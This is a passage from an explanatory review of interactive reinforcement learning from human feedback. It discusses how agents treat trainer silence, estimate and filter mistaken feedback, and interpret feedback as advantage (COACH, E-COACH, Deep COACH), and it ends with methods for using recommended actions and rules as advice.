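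In the first study, 71 people finished training at least one dog. The dog learned the right response to all 12 places in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with the numerical algorithm that ignores silence and 19% with the one that scores it as zero. SABL also needed significantly fewer actions to learn all 12 responses.

SABL's advantage over the numerical learners probably comes from how the algorithms treat repeated key presses. The numerical learners added up every press after an action, so five excited presses made a mistake count five times, and a wrong press followed by a right one cancelled out. SABL used only the last press. Silence doesn't explain the advantage, because the SABL agent in this study assumed that trainers are equally likely to respond to right and wrong actions, so it ignored silence too. Loops don't explain it either, since the dog's choice had no effect on where the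 next rat came from. The study supports treating a person's response as a single message, but a numerical learner that did the same might have closed much of the gap.

The second study is a cleaner test of silence. It compared I-SABL with the same SABL agent, and 26 people, mostly with some experience of training dogs, finished at least one session. I-SABL reached a perfect policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two agents performed equally well until the dog had three quarters of the places right. I-SABL then pulled ahead, as expected if it first needs some clear responses to learn the trainer's habits. The sample is small, though, and most participants had the dog-training experience that makes silence most informative. In both studies, the researchers excluded the roughly 40% of participants who never completed a session.

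With human trainers, the researchers measured how many actions the dog needed. They counted praises and punishments only with simulated teachers, in a 15-by-15 grid. The teacher wanted the agent to reach one of 48 places and perhaps avoid one or two kinds of obstacle. That made 192 possible policies, so one response could rule out many at once. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent settled on the right policy and, in brackets, the number of praises and punishments it received.

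| Simulated teacher | I-SABL | SABL, assuming equal silence rates | SABL, assuming mostly praise | SABL, assuming mostly punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | 44 (39) | 47 (41) | 67 (60) | 66 (58) |
| Mostly praises | 69 (54) | 153 (71) | 65 (51) | usually failed |
| Mostly punishes | 76 (15) | 191 (37) | usually failed | 51 (11) |

An agent that infers the teacher's habit learns almost as fast as one that knows it. With a one-sided teacher, ignoring silence more than doubles the training time. Assuming the opposite habit is far worse than assuming none. The teacher who mostly punishes gives only about 15 signals in all, because she has fewer mistakes to punish as the agent improves, and I-SABL treats her growing silence as approval. These teachers followed SABL's model exactly, so the results show how well the method can work when its assumptions hold.

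### Estimating how often a teacher is wrong

I-SABL learns the silence rates, but its designer still sets the error rate ε. In the rat task, about 8.5% of the volunteers' responses were wrong, compared with about 3.4% of those from the first group of paid workers. One volunteer kept hitting the wrong buttons, and another had trouble with the timing. People judging a harder task could be wrong far more often, and nobody would know the rate in advance.

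Yamagata and colleagues extended Advise to estimate each trainer's C while the agent learns, again by expectation maximisation. They refined a method from *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019). The agent takes its current probability P that an action is right, which comes partly from the environment's reward, and uses it to mark the trainer's labels:

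C = (P × number of "right" labels + (1 − P) × number of "wrong" labels) / all labels

It then recalculates P using the new C, and repeats. Suppose Fido's own experience of the 10 points inside the house has made him 90% sure that going forward is right, and a neighbour has called that step "right" twice and "wrong" eight times. Starting from C = 0.5, the first new estimate of C is (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8) / 10 = 0.26. With C at 0.26, the neighbour's "wrongs" become evidence *for* going forward, so P rises to nearly 1 and C settles at 0.2. The agent does this for each state and action, then averages the results, giving more weight to states where it has more labels and larger learned values.

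With several trainers, the agent multiplies the probabilities from each, so a good trainer has a large influence, one with a C of 0.5 has none, and feedback from one who is usually wrong is treated as evidence for the opposite. Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight trainers with values of C from 0.2 to 0.9, each responding to one action in five. The agent's estimates of C converged on the true values, and it learned faster than an agent that assumed 0.8 for everybody. In tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer with a C of 0.2 was about as useful as one with a C of 0.8.

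Erskine and colleagues replaced the single estimate of C with a range of plausible values for each trainer, so that the agent does not trust a trainer much after a few labels that happen to be right. An agent given the true C from the start still learned better.

A trainer's usefulness also depends on more than accuracy. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), which tests language models as teachers of other models, reports that the stronger problem-solver is not always the better teacher for a particular student. Accurate labels also help little on decisions the learner has already mastered, so Erskine and colleagues had the agent ask for labels on the actions it was least sure about. In their Pac-Man game, the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns faster, was 547 without labels, 632 with labels on random actions and 661 with labels on uncertain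 ones. In a taxi game, choosing the uncertain actions made almost no difference (209 against 210), probably because many routes were good and the agent was often unsure between equally good moves. As in the 2021 work, all the trainers were programs, and each made its mistakes at random.

### Mistakes that depend on the situation

People's mistakes often follow a pattern. A person who does not understand how far a robot's arm can bend will give good advice in the middle of the table and bad advice near the edge. A single value of C for the whole task averages over both areas.

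*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) introduces REPaIR, a method for learning from feedback that may be wrong. It checks each piece of feedback against the engineer's reward, which it assumes is correct. For every combination of state, action and label, the agent remembers the highest total reward it has received in any attempt that included that combination. It rescales these totals so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Trust in a "right" label is the rescaled total, and trust in a "wrong" label is 1 minus that total. The agent keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust, and discards the rest.

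For example, suppose Fido once walked forward and reached the house for 10 points, while every walk through the flowers ended with 0. His trust in a label calling the forward step "wrong" is then 1 − 1 = 0, so he reverses the label.

The check catches serious mistakes better than wasted moves. In the paper's simulated task, the agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. It earned 100 points for finishing correctly, and lost 10 for stopping at the wrong time and 1 for each other action. Putting an object in and taking it out again loses only 2 points out of a range of more than 100, so if someone praised that pointless move, the agent's trust in the praise could still be 0.98.

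Kessler Faulkner and colleagues compared Advise with and without REPaIR, giving wrong feedback in a fixed share of the states so that repeating a label would not help. Because nobody would know the right C in practice, they tried ten values for plain Advise and fixed C at 0.8 when they added REPaIR. With correct feedback in 40% of states, REPaIR beat plain Advise at all ten values. With correct feedback everywhere, it was better than six and worse than three. When they added REPaIR to two methods that store feedback as a number, the result reversed under perfect feedback, and REPaIR did worse than at least half of the settings. Overall, REPaIR offers some protection when an engineer does not know how good the teacher is, but the engineer has to choose two trust thresholds, which the researchers set separately for each algorithm.

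Another experiment tested REPaIR on a robot arm learning to grasp a cup, with a camera in place of the teacher. The gripper completely hid the cup from the camera in a quarter of the positions. REPaIR had the highest average reward over five runs, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.44).

When a method checks the teacher against a reward, the agent can tell which labels are wrong only as far as it has learned the task, and once it has learned the task it no longer needs the labels. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues make this point about REPaIR. The teacher can speed up learning in the meantime, which may be very useful on a slow robot, but such methods don't help someone who wants to train an agent by feedback alone.

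*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) dropped the reward and used a small set of labels known to be correct. A neural network learns from these to predict the teacher's response to any action, then ranks new feedback by how surprising it is. The agent keeps the least surprising labels, flips the most surprising ones, and trains both itself and the network on the result. If the teacher is wrong 30% of the time, the agent keeps 70% of the labels unchanged, so the error rate has to be known.

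Li and colleagues tested the filter on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding a key to open a door. With 30% of the feedback wrong, the agent learned all three tasks, while the same learner without the filter did clearly worse. In the pole task, a version that only removed suspect labels, without flipping any, trained on feedback that was about 95% correct. With 40% wrong, learning became unstable, and the spacecraft no longer landed reliably. The pole task needed only about 25 to 40 clean labels. The filter matters most when feedback is scarce, since with unlimited labels the ordinary learner eventually coped with 40% errors on the pole task. They used scripted teachers with errors spread evenly at random, and left clustered errors and human teachers to future work.

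### A teacher who is always wrong

Yamagata and colleagues remark that a trainer who is always wrong is as helpful as one who is always right, once the agent knows which it is dealing with. The agent cannot learn this from the feedback alone. Suppose Fido comes to a fork. One owner wants him to go left and misjudges 10% of his steps, while another wants him to go right and misjudges 90% of them. If he goes left, each owner praises him with probability 0.9 × (1 − μ⁺), where μ⁺ is the probability that she stays silent about a step she thinks is right. The first owner usually judges the step correctly, and the second usually mistakes a wrong step for a right one. The probabilities of punishment and silence also match, as they do if he goes right, so every possible history of feedback is equally likely from either owner. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on faulty reward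 signals, state the general limit that an agent with an imperfect teacher and no other information cannot tell what behaviour people want.

Having more teachers does not remove the problem. If three agree and one dissents, the agent can tell that they disagree but not which side is right, because the feedback fits both possibilities equally well. Having more actions to choose from helps only if the agent also assumes that no more than one is right. It could then tell that a teacher who called two of three actions "right" was mistaken. But that assumption is often false, as Cederborg and colleagues found when people approved of several good routes in Pac-Man.

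Only information from outside the feedback can break the tie. It can be an engineer's reward, a few verified labels, or the assumption that people are right more often than not, which SABL's designer makes by setting ε below one half. The same holds when the signals have no agreed meaning. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) describes a robot that can detect a gesture but has not been told which action it refers to. The robot learns the meaning using a reward function or a person's praise and criticism.

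The assumption that teachers are usually right seems safe for most of them, and the low error rates in the rat task support it. It is less safe where a whole group shares a misconception or where the outside check is itself wrong. Yamagata and colleagues note that if the estimate of C for a trainer is low, the people running the system should check both the trainer and the reward function, since either could be wrong.

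An agent may also be unable to represent what a person is trying to teach. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists recognising this limitation as an unsolved problem for agents. Suppose Fido's owner praises him for taking the path when it is dry and scolds him when it is muddy. If his states record only which tile he is on, her labels contradict each other about half the time, and an agent that estimates reliability will treat them as guesses.

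## Feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour

A person's labels can also seem contradictory because the learner has changed, as when Fido's owner praises him for the detour in the first week and scolds him for it in the third. Advise and SABL cannot represent this because they assume that an action in a given state is either always right or always wrong. TAMER accounts for it only by giving recent feedback more weight.

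### One step, three responses

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge an action against the learner's earlier behaviour. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed how such a dog behaved. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog went round them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. After every step, the participant moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to praise and treats, which the researchers coded from −50 to +50.

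Each participant watched three walks. The first two were bad, alright or good, depending on their group. The third was always the alright walk, however the participant had used the slider. The table gives the responses to the first step of the third walk, which was the same for everyone.

| First two walks | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
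| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The group whose dog had improved differed significantly from each of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other.

An agent that treats these responses as reward learns a single value for this step. If it trained with all three groups, it would learn their average, about −6, and avoid the step. Avoiding it is right for a good dog, but a bad dog that avoids the long way round goes back through the green tiles. If the agent instead treats each response as a judgement of whether the dog is improving, it has no reason to average them, because each group compared the step with a different dog's behaviour.

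Earlier studies had found that trainers give less praise as the learner improves, but tired trainers would also give less. Tiredness does not explain why people would punish a step that others reward, so the change from reward to punishment is better evidence that feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour than the decline in praise is.

The experiment supports the general idea more firmly than it supports MacGlashan and colleagues' model, in which feedback approximates the advantage. A dog that has been alright all along and takes the alright step again is doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, but people gave it −18.3. The model also predicts the harshest feedback for the dog that got worse, but that dog received slightly milder feedback than the steady one. Perhaps people were annoyed that two rounds of feedback had changed nothing, which would fit Sarin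 and Cushman's finding that teachers respond to whether a learner has kept what it was taught. Each participant also saw only one kind of dog, so the study compares groups and doesn't show any one person reversing a judgement.

### What the advantage predicts

Suppose an agent in some state can choose between three actions that lead to total future rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action is 1 better than usual if the agent always takes the worst action, but 1 worse than usual if it always takes the best.

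| The agent's habit | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the worst | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Always takes the middle one | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Always takes the best | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Real agents behave less rigidly, which makes the advantages a little smaller. An agent that takes the worst action 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time has an average of 1.15, so the middle action has an advantage of +0.85.

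MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the advantage reproduces three practices that behaviour analysts, who study how to change the behaviour of animals and people, teach to trainers. Trainers praise a good action less as the learner adopts it, just as the advantage of the best action shrinks from top to bottom of the table. They respond more strongly to larger improvements. They can also praise a rough approximation at first and punish it once the learner can do better, as with the rat that has to pull a chain.

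Oddly, a trainer who followed the model exactly would never again praise an agent once it behaved perfectly, because no action would then have a positive advantage.

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Actor-critic algorithms have two parts. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how good each state is and, after each step, tells the actor how much better or worse the step went than expected. On average, this number equals the action's advantage. If people's feedback already resembles the advantage, the agent does not need a critic, and the trainer's response f can take its place:

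change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and α sets the size of each adjustment. π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent took, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, and criticism moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the agent getting more feedback on actions it takes more often.

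Suppose the agent with three actions currently chooses the worst 80% of the time, the middle one 15% and the best 5%. Its average is 1.25, so the middle action has an advantage of +0.75. When the agent tries that action, the trainer gives +0.75. With an α of 0.5, this changes the probabilities in a common type of policy to 70%, 24% and 6%. Much later, the agent chooses the best action 80% of the time and the middle one 15%. The middle action is now worse than the agent's average, so the trainer gives −0.75, and the action's probability drops from 15% to 9%. The trainer has given opposite feedback on the same action, and both signals have improved the policy.

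When the trainer is silent, f is 0 and COACH leaves the policy unchanged, so the trainer can stop praising a habit without weakening it. But COACH also learns nothing from silence, whereas SABL could infer a great deal from the silence of a trainer who praises almost every correct step.

COACH also tolerates random mistakes, although it doesn't estimate how often they occur. If a trainer gives the advantage A with the right sign with probability C and the wrong sign otherwise, the average signal is C × A − (1 − C) × A, or (2C − 1) × A. At C = 0.8, this is 60% of the true advantage, so the agent learns more slowly but in the right direction. At C = 0.5 it learns nothing on average, and below that it tends to learn the opposite of what the trainer wants. Even when most signals are right, a single wrong one still pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Unlike Advise, COACH doesn't become harder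 to mislead as evidence accumulates, but for the same reason it adapts faster when a trainer changes her mind.

Two additions make COACH usable in real time. People respond a fraction of a second late, so the agent applies each signal to the action it took a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that is multiplied by a factor λ at each step. With λ = 0.9, a "good" counts fully for the action it refers to, 90% for the one before and 81% for the one before that, so a trainer can approve of a whole sequence with one response.

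### What the guarantee asks of the trainer

The word "convergent" in the name refers to a mathematical result. If the agent follows its own policy and the average feedback for each action equals its advantage, COACH climbs towards a policy whose discounted reward no small change would improve, though it may not be the best policy overall. The result still holds if the feedback is too generous or too harsh by the same amount for every action in a state. A trainer who adds half a point to all her responses does no harm on average, which is useful because most people praise more than they punish.

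The other conditions are harder for a person to meet, because the trainer must have a reward in mind, know the agent's current policy and work out where it would lead. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner, and that in practice she estimates its policy by watching what it does.

Few people would give such feedback. Suppose that Fido always turns back when he reaches the door tile. Stepping forward from the middle tile then leads to no reward, so its advantage is zero, and a trainer who followed the model would say nothing. She would first praise him for going in from the door tile, and would start praising the step to the door tile only once he sometimes went in. Almost any real owner would say "good" as he came up the path. COACH can still learn from such an owner, but the proof does not cover that case.

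The eligibility trace creates a second gap. A trace passes later feedback back to earlier actions, just as a discount factor does with reward. Suppose the owner gives +1 for every step towards the house and −0.5 for every step back, and the agent clears its trace at the end of each walk. With λ = 0.9, stepping back from the door earns the same total of 2.1 as it did for the reward maximiser, against 1 for going in. This problem disappears if the feedback is the true advantage. An agent that follows its own policy is, on average, neither better nor worse than itself, so the later advantages average out to zero and the trace adds nothing on average. COACH with a long trace is therefore safe from positive reward cycles only if the trainer stops praising steps that have become routine. Ho and colleagues found that people's praise does decline in this way, but slowly.

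### Simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER on an eight-by-five grid. The agent had to get from one corner to the other on the same edge without entering the six squares between them. Three kinds of simulated trainer taught each algorithm, with 99 runs for each combination of trainer and algorithm.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH, without a trace |
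|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden square, otherwise 0 | Learned well | Could fail | Did poorly |
| Response to each action: +5 at the goal, +1 for a correct step, −1 on a forbidden square, otherwise 0 | Failed, because it put off reaching the goal | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| The advantage under the agent's current policy | Mostly struggled, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Did very badly at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

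With λ = 0.9, COACH also learned reasonably well from the task reward, though more slowly than Q-learning. So COACH could learn from all three trainers if the designer chose a trace that suited the trainer. The third trainer calculated the exact advantage, which no person could do.

The comparison with TAMER is less informative than it looks, because the paper's rule for the simplified version adds each new response to a running total, whereas Knox and Stone's algorithm learns to predict the response. An agent that adds up advantages and mostly takes the action with the highest total can get stuck. It tries the middle action, earns +1 and repeats it until it becomes the agent's usual behaviour, at which point the trainer gives no more feedback on it. The agent will then find the best action only by exploring at random.

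### The robot

The researchers then used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, who was one of the paper's authors, held a games controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. The robot learned five behaviours:

- approach a pink ball when it is far away, and back off when it is near
- back away from the ball when it is near, and turn away when it is far
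- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- drive to the cylinder

Each took less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked.

The trainer taught the last two behaviours in stages. To teach alternation, the trainer first taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then did the same with the cylinder, and finally put out both. To teach it to drive to the cylinder, the trainer borrowed a method from animal training, in which the animal learns to follow a lure. The robot learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and a single +4 reinforced the whole approach. This worked because the +4 button had its own trace with λ = 0.9999. At 33 milliseconds a step, a signal on that trace takes nearly four minutes to fall by half, compared with about half a second on the trace for the other two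 buttons.

With the same visual features, TAMER learned the first three behaviours but neither of the staged ones. It cannot pass credit back along a sequence as long as the one the lure produced, and it forgot earlier lessons while learning new ones. To show how it forgets, MacGlashan and colleagues taught it to stay still whenever it saw the ball, using many rapid presses, and to drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. When they put out both objects, the robot correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

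TAMER behaves this way because it treats the size of a signal as a prediction target. Suppose the rapid presses have taught it to expect +5 for staying, and it expects +3.5 for driving forward. The trainer then gives a single +1 to indicate that staying is still good, but this is well below the agent's estimate. If the agent moves that estimate halfway towards the new signal, it falls to +3, and driving forward now has the higher estimate. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the action it refers to more likely.

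This is a convincing example of a flaw in TAMER, but the researchers constructed it to expose that flaw. The evidence for COACH on the robot comes from one expert who knew how the algorithm worked and deliberately tapered praise, and the paper describes the results without measuring them. The robot also used a variant of the update that adjusts the preference for each action directly, so the formula that trained it differs slightly from the one in the proof.

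### The missing discount

The strongest objection to COACH concerns its convergence guarantee. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers trainers who give the immediate reward for each step, trainers who give 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one, and trainers who give the advantage. Its abstract states that COACH can behave suboptimally with all three, but the body of the paper accepts that COACH should converge when the feedback is the advantage.

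They trace the problem to the discount factor, which appears in the theory behind COACH but not in the algorithm. The theory gives less weight to states that the agent reaches later, but COACH gives a signal in the tenth step the same weight as one in the first, as if the discount were 1.

The example has five states in a row, with the agent in the middle. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. With a discount γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only when γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5, going right is better, 10 against 9, but COACH with a full trace compares the undiscounted totals, 14 and 10, and goes left.

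Shah and colleagues propose E-COACH, or episodic COACH, which multiplies each signal by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the attempt began, and no longer lets the trace fade. The signal at step 5 then reaches the action at step 2 with weight γ⁵, which is γ² × γ³. The γ³ discounts the signal for arriving three steps after the action, and the γ² gives less weight to the state because it comes two steps into the walk, as the theory requires. They prove that E-COACH converges for all three kinds of feedback, assuming that the trainer gives the feedback consistently. In a simulated ten-by-ten grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three, while TAMER failed with immediate reward and had difficulty with the advantage.

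The diagnosis is correct for a trainer who gives immediate reward, but it is harder to see why the missing discount should matter when the trainer gives 1 for each right action. The target policy then earns the highest possible score at every step, so it is the best policy at any discount, at least if the agent can represent it. Shah and colleagues demonstrate the failure most clearly with a trainer who gives immediate reward, but they also cite Ho and colleagues' finding that people seldom teach this way.

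Their repair has a drawback, because E-COACH maximises the discounted total of whatever feedback the person gives. Averaged over many attempts, its update is the same as that of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for maximising reward. Bahrpeyma classes COACH as guidance that acts on the learning update, separately from methods that replace the reward, but E-COACH comes close to treating feedback as reward again, and it has the same problem with loops. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback adds up marks over an endless series of steps, and the sum is different if the walk ends when Fido goes into the house. From the door tile, going in earns 1 and nothing more. Stepping back earns 0 and stepping forward again earns 1, so with γ = 0.9, pacing for ever is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. Q-learning failed for the same reason with the action-by-action trainer in MacGlashan and colleagues'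 simulation. An owner could avoid the problem by giving 0 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one, as long as she never praised him by mistake.

The factor γᵗ also weakens feedback given late in a long session. On a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds with a discount of 0.99, a signal ten seconds into an attempt would have about 5% of the weight of one at the start, so even clear corrections from the trainer would have almost no effect.

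### Deep COACH in Minecraft

The TurtleBot study relied on hand-designed visual features for a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced these with a neural network that works from raw images, and tested the result, Deep COACH, in Minecraft.

Neural networks usually need far more data than a person can provide by pressing buttons, so Deep COACH makes three changes. Before any human training, a network learns to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images that the agent collected by moving at random. That part is then frozen, which leaves only a small network for the trainer to teach. Deep COACH also stores feedback for reuse, in windows of up to ten actions that each end with a signal, and the agent repeatedly learns from 16 windows drawn at random. Finally, the training rule pushes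 the policy to keep the probabilities of its actions nearly equal, so that a few signals are enough to change which action is most likely.

The last change addresses a problem visible in COACH's formula. When a policy chooses between two actions, the effect of criticizing an action is proportional to the probability that the policy will not take it. Criticism is therefore 50 times weaker when the policy takes the action 99% of the time than when it takes it 50% of the time. In the experiments, the original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change this. Arumugam and colleagues suspect that its simpler network was the cause, but judging by the formula, a very confident policy would probably respond weakly to criticism with any network. This is a serious drawback in a method meant for trainers whose standards change.

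Two of the paper's authors acted as trainers. In one task, the agent had to reach a gold block in the middle of a room, and in the other it had to keep walking clockwise round the edge. Deep COACH learned each task from fewer than 100 feedback signals in 10 to 15 minutes, with the game slowed down to give the trainers time to respond. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, also learned to reach the block reliably, but needed many signals before its behaviour changed. The original COACH, with the same image features, sometimes failed to reach the block.

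On the patrol task, only Deep COACH circled the room steadily. Deep TAMER kept stopping, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also had lapses, but it usually corrected them after a few more updates. The researchers note that an ordinary reward maximiser given points for reaching corners would wait in one and collect them.

As the agent improved, both trainers gave less feedback and eventually almost none, and the agent kept its learned behaviour. Most of the early feedback was criticism, although nearly all of Knox and Stone's trainers had mainly praised. Early criticism is expected if feedback follows the advantage, because a beginner choosing at random among three movements, only one of them right, picks a worse-than-average movement two times out of three. But these trainers knew the theory, and Arumugam and colleagues leave a study with ordinary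 users to future work.

Reusing old feedback also conflicts with the idea behind COACH. If a person's "good" meant "better than what you were doing then", it can become out of date as the agent improves. Suppose the trainer praised the middle of the three actions when the agent usually took the worst. Deep COACH stores that +1 and may use it again after the agent has learned to take the best, when the correct signal would be −1. The algorithm adjusts for changes in how likely the agent is to take the action, but leaves the signal unchanged. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the lapses on the patrol task to updates from stored feedback, though they do not test whether out-of-date praise was the cause.

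Deep COACH also always takes its most likely action, so that the trainer can see clearly what it has learned. The researchers accept that this departs from the theory, which requires the agent to choose actions at random according to its probabilities. The departure matters most when the trainer is generous, because extra praise cancels out only if every action gets its share. If the agent always takes its most likely action, all the praise goes to that action.

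### Mistakes and changing standards

Before Li and colleagues tested how Deep COACH copes with wrong labels, only its developers had trained it. With unlimited feedback, it learned the pole task even when 40% of the labels were wrong, as the (2C − 1) calculation suggests. With a limited amount, its performance deteriorated and it eventually unlearned what it knew. Limited feedback is the realistic condition, because a person gives perhaps 100 signals, and errors among so few have little chance to average out.

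Li and colleagues got a similar improvement when they added the filter from CANDERE-COACH to Deep TAMER, so the gain has little to do with interpreting feedback as an advantage. The filter may work against that interpretation, because it assumes that each action in each state has only one correct response. MacGlashan and colleagues' participants broke that assumption when they praised the alright step from one dog and punished it from another. If an owner starts to criticise a detour she used to praise, her new responses will differ from the filter's predictions, and the filter may turn them back into praise, at least until its predictions catch up.

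*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) handles changing standards without modelling why they change. It uses recordings of 50 people who had each trained agents in three video games by giving continuous ratings, for 5 minutes in a bowling game and 10 in each of the others. Very similar clips from different moments in a session often had very different ratings. The method assumes that a person's standard stays roughly constant for five seconds. It compares every pair of the ten ratings in each five-second window and records only which clip the person rated higher, or a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. A reward model then learns from these comparisons.

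For example, suppose Fido's owner rates trampling the flowers at −0.8 and the detour at +0.6 in the first week, then rates the detour at −0.4 and the direct walk at +0.2 in the third. The detour's average rating is +0.1, almost as high as the direct walk's. But comparing ratings only within each week shows that she prefers the detour to trampling and the direct walk to the detour, which has been her ranking all along. COACH would use her change of standard to update the policy as she gives the feedback, whereas Ji and Chen's method recovers a fixed ranking that the agent can keep learning from after she has left.

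Ji and Chen tested this by letting agents keep training after the people had left, for 15 minutes in the bowling game and 50 minutes in the others. Their main baseline, GUIDE, learned to predict the ratings directly. With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the comparisons outperformed GUIDE in all three games. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen instead compared clips from the whole session, which supports the idea that people's standards had shifted. The similar clips with different ratings are weaker evidence, since an inattentive person would also rate similar clips differently.

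Across all 50 people, the method fell slightly behind GUIDE in a treasure-finding game, so converting ratings into comparisons does not make up for poor ratings. Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on every pair of clips and trained a new model on the share of votes each clip received. This was the best method in all three games, and in two of them it beat a reward designed by experts. It worked about as well with all 50 people as with the best 15. Pooling everyone's comparisons to train a single model did better in the bowling game but worse in the other two, where people's judgements of similar clips conflicted more.

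Voting works here because everyone wanted the agent to win the same game, so a minority view was probably a mistake. The two groups of 17 who disagreed about Fido's step back along the path would have split the vote evenly, and that result looks the same as one from voters who couldn't tell two clips apart.

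## Recommended actions and rules as advice

In every method described so far, a person can respond only after the agent acts. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) points out that advice lets a person prevent a bad action, while feedback only lets them complain about it afterwards.

Advice can be a recommended action, such as "go forward", or a rule, such as "if there are flowers beside you, go forward". Both require more knowledge than feedback does. Zhang and colleagues note that sports coaches can guide athletes whose skills they could not demonstrate. An adviser, however, has to know a good action before the agent takes one. According to Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, recommended actions improve learning only if the person knows a nearly optimal policy.

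### Turning a rule into part of the learner

In McCarthy's Advice Taker, people would state facts and goals in formal logic, and the program would deduce what to do. But a program that only deduces cannot detect false statements from its user.

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) combined advice with trial and error. A person watches the agent learn and can make suggestions at any time, using a simple programming language with if-then rules and loops. Their system translates each suggestion into a small piece of neural network and inserts it into the agent's utility function, which estimates how good each action is.

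Suppose the rule is "if you are on the middle tile and there are flowers beside you, go forward". In a typical translation, the system adds a unit with two inputs, one for each condition. Each true condition contributes 4, and the unit has a threshold of 6. When both conditions hold, the total of 8 passes the threshold and the unit outputs 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. When only one holds, the total of 4 falls short and the unit outputs 0.12. A link from this unit raises the estimated value of going forward. If the link has a strength of 5, it adds 4.4 points when both conditions hold and 0.6 when only one does.

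These numbers are ordinary network weights, so the agent keeps adjusting them as it learns. If Fido follows the rule and keeps getting less reward than he expected, the link weakens until the rule has almost no effect. If going forward is just as good where there are no flowers, he can learn to apply the rule there too. The designer still has to choose how many points a rule is worth at the start, as with praise that counts as reward, but experience can correct a bad choice.

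In Maclin and Shavlik's experiments, good advice produced statistically significant gains in reward. It helped at any stage of training, and later advice brought further gains. *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, by Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, later used advice as a soft constraint on what the agent learns. The agent can follow, refine or ignore the constraint, and its weight decreases over time.

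### Four ways to use a recommended action

A recommended action is simpler than a rule because it applies to one moment, and the simplest way to use it is to obey it. Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, compare this approach to a teacher guiding a child's hand to draw a shape. An agent that obeys does exactly as well as the adviser on the steps the adviser covers.

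The agent can also follow advice only some of the time. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), a study of simulated teachers, varies how often the agent does so and calls this "learner obedience". *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that keeps each piece of advice, applies it to similar states, and relies on it less and less unless the person gives new advice.

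An agent can also weigh the advice against its own estimate. *The Actor-Advisor* does this by multiplying the agent's policy by the advice and rescaling. Suppose Fido's policy gives 30% to going forward, 60% to the flowers and 10% to going back. His owner's advice rules out the flowers and is neutral about the rest, so the result is 75% for going forward and 25% for going back. Advise multiplies probabilities in the same way, but it first has to collect labels on the flowers, whereas the owner's advice works on the first walk.

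Finally, the agent can store the recommendation as a training example. In behavioural cloning, it learns to copy the person's choice in each state, as a program learns to label photographs. Zhang and colleagues describe the method's main weakness, which is that small errors take the agent into states the person never visited, where it has no examples to copy, and the errors compound. DAgger reduces this problem by letting the agent act, collecting the person's choices in the states it reaches, and retraining it on everything collected so far.

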